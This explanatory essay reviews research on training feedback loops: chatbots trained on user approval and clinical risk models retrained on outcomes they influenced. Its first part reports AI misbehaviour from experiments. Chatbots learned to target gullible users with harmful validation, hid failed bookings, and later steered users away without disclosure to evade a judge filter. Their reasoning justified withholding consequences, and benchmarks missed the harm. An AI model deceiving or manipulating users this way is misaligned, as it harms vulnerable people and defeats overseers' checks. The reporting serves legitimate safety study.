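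The majority need not outvote a small gameable group. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 percent of users are gameable. Honest replies please 80 percent of ordinary users but only 30 percent of gameable ones, while replies that validate the harmful behaviour please 40 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of gameable ones.

| Strategy | Approval, ordinary users (98%) | Approval, gameable users (2%) | Average approval |
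|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Validates only gameable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |
| Validates everyone | 40% | 90% | 41.0% |

Validating everyone would sharply lower ratings, so training would quickly eliminate that behavior. Validating only the gameable users triples their approval without lowering anyone else's, since ordinary users would see no difference. The average rises by just 1.2 points, which a developer running an A/B test would probably take for a small improvement.

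The strategy depends on telling the two groups apart. If the model estimates that a user is gameable with probability *q*, validation wins approval with probability 0.9*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), and honesty with probability 0.3*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*). Validation is more likely to win approval when *q* is above 40 percent. Since only 2 percent of users are gameable, reaching that threshold takes a clue about 33 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. With a weaker clue, the model would get the most approval by being honest with everyone.

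The experiment gave the chatbot strong clues about which users were gameable. Each conversation came with notes about the user, like those some chatbots store between sessions. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

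Follow-up tests varied the clues, but in populations where half the users were gameable:

- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour (red for gameable users and blue for the rest), the chatbot learned to target users even faster. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful.
- With no notes and only subtle differences in the user's message, it struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
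- When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to work out who was gameable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

These tests show that the chatbot can learn from arbitrary clues, but they are easier than the case where only 2 percent of users are gameable. With the approval rates above and half of users gameable, validating everyone would get 65 percent approval and being honest with everyone would get 55 percent, so the chatbot would gain approval by validating any user it couldn't classify. At 2 percent, it would get more approval by being honest with those users. Williams and colleagues demonstrated targeting of a small minority only with explicit notes and in the therapy setting.

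The result still matters for personalised chatbots, because stored notes that can help a chatbot adapt to a person's needs also provide the information that targeting requires. Williams and colleagues compare the outcome to a backdoor, harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue appears in the input. Attackers usually plant backdoors deliberately, but here ordinary feedback training created one.

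### Adding safety data and filtering the feedback

The first remedy Williams and colleagues tried was to mix examples from two public safety datasets into each round of training. The harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when safety examples made up 75 percent of the data. This may be because general safety examples rarely include users with the traits that trigger the harmful replies, so the model can learn to behave safely in the safety examples and still reply harmfully to those users.

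The researchers also tried filtering the feedback with a judge model (GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model), discarding any conversation it flagged as harmful, whatever rating the user had given. They tested several versions: a short general instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that used rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the better ones didn't reliably add up when combined.

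The booking results show how filtering can backfire. The judge was told that users couldn't see errors, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. With the filter in place, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking instead. In one example, a user who wants to fly to Bali mentions a worry about the monkeys at its temples, and then the flight search fails. The chatbot's written plan is to discuss the monkeys and suggest other dates or destinations, with no mention of the failed search.

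This is arguably harder to detect than a lie, because a traveller with a false booking will eventually find out, while someone who decides against the trip may never suspect anything. The filter had removed the behaviour the judge could recognise, and training then favoured the highest-rated behaviour that remained.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from those that remained, which were mainly borderline. So even a judge that works well on single conversations may not prevent harm, because small steps in the same direction can add up over many rounds of training.

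### Tests that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tested their chatbots on two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Their harmful chatbots often scored no worse than the original model. When only 2 percent of users had been gameable, there was no difference in scores.

The tests used quiz questions, pieces of work for comment and unfinished sentences, none of which resembles a conversation with a vulnerable user in crisis. They missed the harmful behaviour even though it carried over from the situations used in training to new topics within each setting, and sometimes to a different setting, as when the chatbot trained to give harmful advice also lied about bookings.

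Adding safety data made the tests more misleading. The chatbots trained with it scored better but still behaved harmfully in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on the scores could easily conclude that the safety data had worked.

Having a judge model read the conversations was more useful. It could identify most of the overt harm in the therapy and politics conversations, but it often missed subtle steering in the other two settings. Outside evaluators would struggle to do the same because they usually lack the kind of conversations the developer trained the model on.

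The researchers also asked a therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, the chatbot wrote that a man trying to quit methamphetamine needed the drug to keep his job, and that its reply should avoid mentioning the consequences. A monitor that checks for open malice would miss most such cases, but one that checks for plans to withhold information might catch some. The instructions for these examples pressed the model to explain its motives at length, and written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

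### Simulated users and small models

No real person rated any of these replies, so Cursor's objection to simulated users applies here too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is also small compared with the models behind popular chatbots.

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a few users to give bad feedback, and the 2 percent experiment suggests that a model can learn to identify them. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that most users are sensible, but the simulated users came with notes that described them as gullible. Clues about real users may be much weaker, and the figures above suggest that a weak clue is not enough when gameable users are rare.

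They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on feedback led models to mislead human annotators about factual and programming questions. They argue that users should be easier to game than annotators, because a chatbot often has some information about its user but usually has none about the annotator who will grade it. The study supports the claim that people can reward convincing mistakes. It doesn't test whether models target vulnerable people, which would be expensive to study with real users and hard to justify ethically.

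The evidence from deployed products is less direct. A Meta chatbot trained on real users' heart reactions learned to say goodbye needlessly, which shows that user feedback can teach a model odd habits, though this one is mild. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew because it was sycophantic, is a more serious case and involved a much larger model. Neither case shows a model singling out vulnerable users.

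Williams and colleagues note that the best-known incidents of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. The incidents include a man's suicide and another man's plan to kill the Queen. They suggest that training on user feedback may have contributed, but a handful of cases can't establish the cause. Companion chatbots may attract more people in distress, and a chatbot can encourage a dangerous idea without such training.

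Williams and colleagues repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (weights), compared with 8 billion for the Llama model. Harmful behaviour increased substantially after training, even though the team had spent less time tuning the method for these models, so the result isn't peculiar to one small model. Still, 27 billion parameters is a modest size. A more capable chatbot may be better at identifying vulnerable users, but a judge more capable than GPT-4o-mini may be better at detecting the manipulation, so greater capability could make the problem worse or better.

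The theory also predicts that longer training periods reward deeper changes in what people want, but for now this rests on the mathematics and the experiments leave it largely untested. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the process was unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with training on one or two turns. They blame the training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, which may be right.

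Defenders of user feedback also argue that a sensible company would not train on approval alone. In the basic experiments, the simulated user's rating was the only reward, whereas Meta combined hearts with other scores. In the invented example, validating a gameable user raises the chance of approval by 60 points. If approval had a weight of 0.3, this would add 18 points to the combined reward, and any larger penalty from the other scores would make honesty the better strategy again. But the penalty applies only when the other reward models score the reply as harmful. They would probably penalise a reply that openly recommends gambling, but they might not penalise a suggestion to visit Bali in a different month.

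## The case that a deployed model spoils its own training data

When a hospital retrains a risk model on patients' outcomes, those outcomes depend partly on what the old model predicted. This would be a problem even if users only ever rewarded what was good for them, although most of the objections to training on approval would then disappear.

The direction of the error depends on how clinicians respond to a high-risk prediction. Giving the patient more treatment makes the danger look smaller in the records than it is, and giving less makes it look greater.

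### A correct warning disappears

A prognostic model is supposed to change what clinicians do. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out, in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, that those changes can alter later data, including how often the predicted outcome occurs.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency hospital admission. A risk score reflects this, so doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them need admission. The developer then fits a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, and the new score underestimates the drug's danger.

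A hypothetical example shows the effect of one retraining. Suppose that 30 percent of patients who stay on the drug need emergency admission within a year, compared with 10 percent of those who stop. The first score correctly gives patients on the drug a risk of 30 percent, and doctors act on any score above 20 percent. They persuade 80 percent of these patients to stop, so the group's admission rate falls to 14 percent (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10). The retrained score therefore gives a patient on the drug a risk of 14 percent, which is below the doctors' threshold. If doctors rely on the new score, they leave patients on the drug, and the admission rate returns to 30 percent.

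The data are labelled correctly, and 14 percent is the correct risk for a patient whose doctor sees the old score. In the paper's notation, the old score, ρ₀, estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome *Y* for a patient with characteristics *X*. The new score estimates E[*Y* | *X*, do(ρ₀)], the expected outcome for the same patient when the hospital shows ρ₀ to people who can act on it. That condition no longer holds once the new score replaces the old one, because those people no longer see ρ₀.

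Lenert and colleagues argue that the same effect makes a model appear to degrade faster the more the model and the treatments it prompts improve outcomes. In the drug example, the first score predicts 300 admissions per 1,000 patients but only 140 occur, so the score seems to exaggerate the risk, although it was right and helped prevent 160 admissions. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* also proves that a better method of fitting scores can make observed performance worse at the next update, and warns that a hospital might therefore reject a real improvement.

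The problem doesn't arise if nobody acts on the prediction. For example, a surgeon can use EuroSCORE II to tell patients their prognosis without using it to recommend for or against an operation.

### A pessimistic prediction seems to come true

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with venovenous ECMO, life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the patient's blood outside the body. It takes a lot of resources and often causes complications, so a hospital might offer it only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. In their hypothetical example, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 estimates a 9 percent chance for a stem-cell transplant recipient with severe lung failure. The hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. After five years of such decisions, the developer retrains the model, and its estimate for similar patients falls to zero.

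The original estimate may have been accurate. If so, about nine in every 100 of these patients died because the policy denied them ECMO. Before the retraining, an improvement of one percentage point would have made the group eligible again, but afterwards it would take ten. The hospital cannot discover that ECMO has improved for these patients because none of them receives it.

The hospital also based its decision on the wrong quantity, because a low chance of survival does not mean treatment is useless. Balcarcel and colleagues note that ECMO may be futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant, yet worthwhile for a stem-cell patient whose risk of death is also high.

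Most of the excluded patients would have died even on ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts these cases as self-fulfilling too, because the prediction changed how the patients died, though not whether they died. Their charts look the same as those of patients whom ECMO would have saved, so clinicians cannot tell from the charts which patients they were wrong about.

Wrongly excluding a whole group from treatment is harder to notice than losing a warning. If a score stops flagging a dangerous drug, patients who stay on it are admitted to hospital, so the danger can show up again in the next retraining. This is one reason repeated updates may swing back and forth. But if a hospital stops treating a whole group, there are no treated patients whose outcomes could show that the model is wrong, and the error can last for as long as clinicians follow the model.

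### False alarms become recorded deaths

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this kind of self-fulfilling error using real records from 31,269 intensive-care stays at one US hospital, about 10 percent of which ended in death. In the scenario, the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and a clinician who trusts it gives palliative care instead of treatment, so the patient dies. The researchers therefore changed a patient's label from survival to death whenever the simulated clinician trusted a false alarm. They left the labels unchanged for deaths the model had failed to predict, assuming those patients would have died whatever anyone did.

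When clinicians trusted every prediction, the false positive rate rose with each update. In one experiment it started at 20 percent, and the researchers reset the alert threshold after each update to keep it there on the data they had collected. It still rose on separate test patients, whose labels the model could not affect, while the AUC stayed stable.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a model makes predictions for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would die even with normal care. It predicts 80 of those deaths and raises 180 false alarms, and clinicians trust all of its predictions.

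| | Outcome with normal care | Outcome in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 280 |
| Survivors | 900 | 720 |
| Deaths the model predicted | 80 (80%) | 260 (93%) |
| False alarms | 180 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 0% |

The charts show no false alarms from the model. Its AUC on the recorded labels is at least 0.93, because 260 of the 280 patients who died had higher scores than every survivor. A hospital that accepts a false positive rate of 20 percent therefore seems to have room to lower the threshold until the model flags 144 of the 720 recorded survivors. But the model would then flag 324 of the 900 patients who would survive with normal care, so its actual false positive rate would be 36 percent. Another round would raise that rate to 49 percent.

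The model ranks the patients in the same order throughout, so its AUC on the true outcomes never changes. AUC can miss the problem even when the labels are correct, because it ignores the threshold. It is even more misleading on the recorded labels, because the model's mistakes count as successes.

AUC did fall in some of the other experiments. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) did worse when the researchers updated it every year on corrupted labels than when they trained it only on data from 1996 and 1997. With clean labels, yearly updates were clearly better. A developer who doesn't know how much the model has influenced the labels therefore can't tell whether to update it every year.

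The false positive rate rose fastest when updates used only the latest records, and more slowly when updates also included the original training data. Refitting the model on only the past year's data was one of the worst options, although earlier research had recommended it for keeping up with changes at the hospital.

Sceptical clinicians slowed the decline considerably in the simulations. Some followed the model between 50 and 90 percent of the time, and others trusted it less as its false positive rate rose. Falling trust helped with one type of model but not with the random forest, whose errors did not show up in the data that the clinicians used to judge it.

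Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. Its central assumption is that every time a clinician trusts a false alarm, a patient who would otherwise have lived dies. Most hospital alerts are meant to prompt more treatment, so the drug example is a better guide to them.

### Simulated treatment that works

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, consider earlier work on feedback loops unrealistic because it assumes that doctors rigidly follow wrong predictions. Their simulations, which use data from 130,000 patients in two large hospital systems, focus on correct, useful warnings. The main quantity is the effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that clinicians act on and that prevent the outcome. At a rate of 5 percent, clinicians prevent five of every 100 deaths that the model correctly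 predicts, and the chart records those patients as survivors.

The researchers retrained a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care, each time setting the threshold to catch 90 percent of deaths. At the 5 percent rate, a single retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms would rise from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as the drug example would suggest.

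The effect is surprisingly large for so few changed labels, and it grew slowly as the rate increased. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at a rate of 5 percent, and only to 0.41 at 50 percent. If prevented deaths caused all the damage, preventing ten times as many would probably have lowered specificity much further.

Neglect of patients whom the model rated as safe may explain some of the loss. Vaid and colleagues assumed in their simulation that 1 percent of the patients correctly rated as safe would die of neglect, whatever the effective intervention rate. If 10 percent of patients die and the specificity is 0.44, then among 1,000 patients there would be four or five prevented deaths and about four deaths from neglect. The deaths from neglect all have low scores, so to catch 90 percent of recorded deaths, the hospital would have to lower its threshold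 towards those scores, which produces many more false alarms. Neglect cannot be the whole explanation, because Vaid and colleagues say that retraining harms a model even with little or no neglect. But the 39 percent loss doesn't measure the effect of successful treatment alone.

They also found that one model can contaminate the training data of another. In a second simulation, a hospital used a model to predict acute kidney injury and later trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. At an effective intervention rate of 50 percent, interventions prompted by the kidney model prevented 185 of those deaths, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Even if a hospital leaves its kidney model unchanged for years, using it could still spoil the training data for later models.

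Models that diagnose a condition the patient already has are less likely to spoil their own training data, because treatment can't change a past diagnosis. But they can still influence who receives care first, and so affect the outcomes that developers later use to train prognostic models.

### A harmful model with a good AUC

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a harmful model does not always become worse at separating patients who do well from those who do badly, even without retraining.

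Their hypothetical example concerns radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it uses a model to restrict radiotherapy to those likely to live longest. Patients with slow-growing tumours tend to live longer, so they keep getting radiotherapy, while patients with fast-growing tumours stop getting it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now treats the patients who don't benefit instead of those who would.

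Suppose two groups of equal size, one with slow tumours and one with fast tumours, all received radiotherapy, and 60 percent of the slow group and 40 percent of the fast group survived for six months. If the fast group stops receiving radiotherapy, its survival falls to 20 percent. The model's AUC then rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the groups has grown. The model seems to have improved, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours die within six months.

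In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, patients fall into two groups, and before the hospital introduced the model it treated either everyone or no one. The model therefore changes the treatment of only one group. A hospital that knows its previous policy can work out what a change in AUC means:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Previous policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
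|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. A new alert that prompts useful treatment for high-risk patients belongs in the bottom row, where a falling AUC is a good sign. A hospital would be wrong to withdraw the alert because of that drop.

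Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, is more informative here. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast tumours would survive, but only 20 percent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then either it did not change anyone's treatment or the changes did not affect outcomes. A well-calibrated model should therefore become miscalibrated if its deployment changes outcomes, whether it helps or harms patients.

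Retraining removes this sign. The new model predicts 20 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre continues to withhold radiotherapy, and 20 percent of these patients survive. Anyone who checks the new model will find that its predictions match the outcomes.

The result depends on the simple setting, and few hospitals have treated everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues do not recommend using the table to evaluate new models. They would prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

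### The estimate from CHARTwatch

Most of this evidence is hypothetical cases and simulations with assumed responses from clinicians. Colacci and colleagues tried to measure those responses for CHARTwatch, the Toronto deterioration alert. According to *From compute to care*, the software updates its predictions every hour and sends high-risk alerts to phones that ward doctors and charge nurses carry.

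The team surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented deterioration. They simulated retraining with a range of effective intervention rates and judged that a rate of 10 percent best represented CHARTwatch. They concluded that contamination bias, the distortion from retraining on outcomes that the model has changed, would alter CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2 percent at any one retraining, although the effects would add up over time.

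The contrast with the worst case is largely due to the number of misleading labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without an alert. At the team's assumed detection rate of 70 percent, the model would catch 70 of them, and alerts would prevent deterioration in seven. Retraining would then use seven misleading labels, compared with 180 in the example where clinicians believed every false prediction of death.

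The clinicians' responses suggest why the rate was low. When they expected an alert, they may already have been treating the patient. Only 30 of the 100 alerts were both unexpected and convincing, and some of those patients would have deteriorated despite treatment or recovered without it.

This reasoning does not explain the gap between CHARTwatch and the simulations by Vaid and colleagues. In the simulations with a 5 percent rate, alerts prevented fewer deaths than the seven deteriorations here, yet the AUC fell by almost 10 percent. The assumed deaths from neglect may explain part of the gap. Intensive-care patients also differ from patients on medical wards. In addition, Vaid and colleagues report large swings in performance from one interval to the next, so the loss after a single retraining may be unusually large.

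The CHARTwatch figure could also understate the problem, because it is a change in AUC. In the kidney simulation, AUC fell by 4 percent while specificity fell by about 14 percent. Adam, who also co-wrote the CHARTwatch study, warned in 2020 that AUC can stay steady while false alarms multiply. A change in AUC of under 2 percent therefore doesn't rule out a more noticeable rise in false alarms.

The 10 percent rate is uncertain too. If it means that 10 of the 100 alerts prevented deterioration, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 percent, given chance alone. Somebody also had to judge what would have happened to each patient without the alert, which no survey or chart can establish. And the results come from a conference poster about one hospital, which has much less detail than a full paper would.

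Small losses could still matter over many years. If each yearly retraining reduced the AUC by 1 percent, ten retrainings would lower it from 0.85 to about 0.77. But Vaid and colleagues found that performance levelled off after the first few retrainings.

For now, the CHARTwatch estimate gives us reason to doubt that one retraining will ruin a typical alert system. We can infer little from it about models that clinicians use to withhold treatment, where the contamination works in the opposite direction and fewer patients remain to reveal it.

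### Repairing the data

The most obvious fix is to remove the suspect records before retraining. Colacci and colleagues tried removing every patient who had an alert and did not deteriorate, and found that this may reduce the bias. But this removes ordinary false alarms as well as the patients whom the alert saved. Every remaining patient with an alert deteriorated, so the model can no longer learn from its false alarms and might overestimate risk.

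Adam and colleagues had more success when they dropped every patient the model had flagged, whatever the outcome. This worked almost as well as removing only the wrong labels, which a real hospital could not identify. However, it improved the AUC on this dataset even without a feedback loop, so it may work less well elsewhere. In the retraining simulations by Vaid and colleagues, the available repairs did not restore the lost specificity. They did mostly restore the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises across all thresholds how the share of correct alerts changes as the model catches more deaths.

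*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This could help in the ECMO example if some hospitals still treat stem-cell patients. But those hospitals would probably choose the patients with the best chances, so their results might overstate how well other patients would do.

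Several of these repairs require the hospital to know which predictions clinicians acted on. Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to start recording this immediately, because outcomes that a model has influenced stay in the records permanently.

A more ambitious approach is to predict what would happen under each treatment. In the drug example, the model would give a patient a risk of 30 percent on the drug and 10 percent off it, and those estimates would remain correct however many patients stopped taking the drug. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach where it is feasible. Ideally, the data would come from randomised trials. A developer who uses ordinary records has to assume that they contain every important reason why doctors treated one patient and not another.

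A hospital may already have patients whose care the model doesn't influence. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes Verma and colleagues' evaluation of CHARTwatch, which covered 13,649 general-medicine admissions and 8,470 admissions to specialist wards that didn't receive its alerts. Outcomes on the specialist wards are largely free of contamination, but the patients there have different illnesses, so a model trained on them might not suit general medicine.

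*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* proposes a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom the hospital never calculates the score. If the hospital chooses them at random, their outcomes show directly what happens without the model. But these patients lose whatever protection the score provides. In the drug example, a hold-out set of 100 patients on the drug would have about 30 emergency admissions instead of 14.

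## The case for fixed models and reviewed updates

The most cautious view holds that where errors can injure people, a model should stay the same between releases, and somebody should specify, test and approve each change before it reaches patients. One attraction of this approach is that a hospital that never retrains its model has no contaminated training data to repair.

The main argument for fixed models is that a test result applies to the version tested. If a hospital spends a year evaluating a sepsis alert whose weights change every night, it has evaluated hundreds of slightly different models and may have little evidence about the one now in use. Clinicians also learn from experience how far to trust an alert, and a new version can make that experience misleading. After an injury, investigators need to know exactly which model produced the output. Mistakes can also be harder to undo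 than a bad edit to code, because a patient whose deterioration went unnoticed may not recover.

### Locked, planned and continuous change

A locked model stays the same until its developer releases a new version, which a regulator may have to review if the change is significant. Under a predetermined change control plan, the regulator approves certain changes in advance, and the developer can release them once they pass the tests in the plan. A continuously learning model updates itself from new data during use, without a human decision before each change.

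A plan could in principle authorise continuous learning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is willing to consider automatic updates, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers firmly limit how far the updates can go.

It is unclear whether FDA has authorised any device that learns continuously in use. Its guidance on change plans names none and gives only hypothetical examples. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) described FDA's practice at the time as approving locked algorithms and reviewing later updates separately. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reported that healthcare still relied mainly on static models. Neither paper gives a recent count of continuously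 learning devices, but both suggest that such devices were rare or absent.

### The US change control plan

In December 2022, Congress gave FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced the December 2024 version. Both versions describe a plan with the same three parts. According to a newsletter from The FDA Group, a consultancy, the 2025 update removed references to Biden-era AI policy.

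One of the hypothetical devices in the 2024 version is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms.

The manufacturer first describes each planned change. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, and wants to know whether software or people will implement them, whether every hospital will get the same update, and how often updates will occur. In the alarm's description, the manufacturer promises a significant reduction in false alarms and says that sensitivity, the share of unstable patients the software detects, will stay within a set margin of the original device's.

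The second part is a protocol for making and testing the change. It covers how the manufacturer will collect and label data, retrain the model, evaluate it and deliver the update. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. The manufacturer compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If the new version misses the criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

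The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how one change might affect another, and their combined effect.

FDA reviews the plan along with the device. After that, the manufacturer can release any change that follows the plan without a new submission, though it should tell users what has changed and monitor the results. Changes to the plan itself generally need a new submission. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law. But once FDA has authorised a plan, departing from it can make the device illegal to sell.

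| Hypothetical device | Change covered by the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Use on more phones with suitable cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Ventilator advice | Retraining for one group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard |
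| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Retraining to find more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The ventilator example shows how strict the system is. The manufacturer makes a change the plan allows, but still has to go back to FDA because it cannot use the planned method for deciding which answers are correct.

These tests take a lot of data. Suppose the original alarm detects 90 percent of unstable patients and the plan allows a loss of up to 2 percentage points. If the new version also detects 90 percent in testing, the manufacturer needs about 860 unstable patients for the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval to reach 88 percent. If one patient in ten becomes unstable, the manufacturer would have to follow about 8,600 patients. It could not collect this much new test data every few hours, or even every week at most hospitals.

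The guidance also has a gap in its appendix of more than 80 questions for manufacturers. The questions include whether retraining might introduce bias and whether the data will keep up with changes in clinical practice, but none directly addresses whether the device has altered the outcomes that the manufacturer will use to retrain and test it. A manufacturer could therefore follow an approved plan carefully and still retrain the device on contaminated outcomes.

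The rules are less settled for general-purpose models. The FDA has requested public feedback on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (Craven, 2026, *FDA releases draft guidance on gen AI-enabled devices*). The FDA Group describes a petition on whether a model that interprets images and text is itself a device if the seller expects hospitals to fine-tune it on their own data. Hospitals may also find it hard to tell whether such a model is locked. Vendors often host these systems and update them continuously, and hospitals can see only some of the changes (Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026, *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*).

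### European and UK rules

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take measures against any such loops.

This clearly covers a model that wrongly predicts deaths and then learns from deaths that its predictions caused. It less clearly covers a correct warning that prevents a hospital admission and later looks like a false alarm, because that output was not biased. Such a warning can still make the next model worse. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it once a year and releases the result as a new version.

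The Act also has an equivalent of the US plan. Under Article 43(4), a continuously learning system can change without a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) if the developer specified the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the high-risk rules will now take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

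The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency supports planned changes in principle. In 2023 it joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a short set of guiding principles. The three regulators want plans to have clear limits, reflect the level of risk, be based on evidence, be transparent to users and cover the product's whole life.

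### Fixed models can decay

The strongest objection to fixed models is that a model can become wrong without changing. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (Otokiti, Ozoude and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sepsis model that uses blood lactate. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so the model learns to treat the order itself as a warning sign. If the hospital then starts testing many more patients, an order becomes a much weaker sign of sepsis, and the fixed model will overestimate those patients' risk.

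Vela and colleagues examined 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields and found that performance degraded in 91 percent of them. People often cite this figure to show how common such decay is. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, warn that it is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade, and that decay is a risk but not inevitable. A hospital also cannot use the figure to predict how large the loss will be or whether it would affect patients.

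Much of the medical evidence has a different weakness. Davis and colleagues point out that most studies of model performance over time use research datasets or registries, not predictions from models in daily use, so they examined two live models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

One model predicts whether a patient will have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide within 30 days. Its main measure was the number needed to screen, which is the number of patients the model flags for each one who has the outcome. The typical monthly figure was 19 in the first year, but it rose to 136 in February 2021, which means the share of flagged patients who had the outcome fell from about 5 percent to under 1 percent.

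However, the model had hardly deteriorated. The hospital had started using it on a much broader group of patients, in whom the outcome was presumably rarer. The figure for the original group was still 22. Someone who saw only the overall figure could easily have concluded that the model was out of date.

The other model predicts readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital, and the hospital uses it to judge quality of care. After local adjustment, its predictions remained largely accurate from January 2018 to March 2022, although actual readmissions may have begun to fall below predicted ones in the final year. Davis and colleagues note that this could mean the predictions were becoming less accurate or the hospital was getting better at preventing readmissions. If care had improved, retraining the model to match the new rate would hide that improvement.

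Two models at one hospital are enough to show that a locked model can remain useful for years and that a worsening performance figure does not always mean the model needs retraining, but they are too few to estimate how often models' performance declines.

### Finding the cause before retraining

Defenders of fixed models accept that some will decay, but reply that a fall in performance should trigger an investigation first. Yousef and colleagues treat retraining as one option after the hospital has found the cause, and the appropriate response varies a good deal:

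| What has changed | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|
| The records system stores data in a new format | Repair the data feed |
| The laboratory has a new scanner or stain | Check the model on the new images before using it |
| The hospital applies the model to new kinds of patient | Evaluate those patients separately |
| The disease is rarer but the risk factors work as before | Adjust the model's baseline risk |
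| The risk factors no longer predict the outcome in the same way | Refit part or all of the model |
| The training labels turn out to be wrong | Correct the labels, then retrain |
| Clinicians prevent the outcomes the model predicts | Account for their treatment before any retraining |

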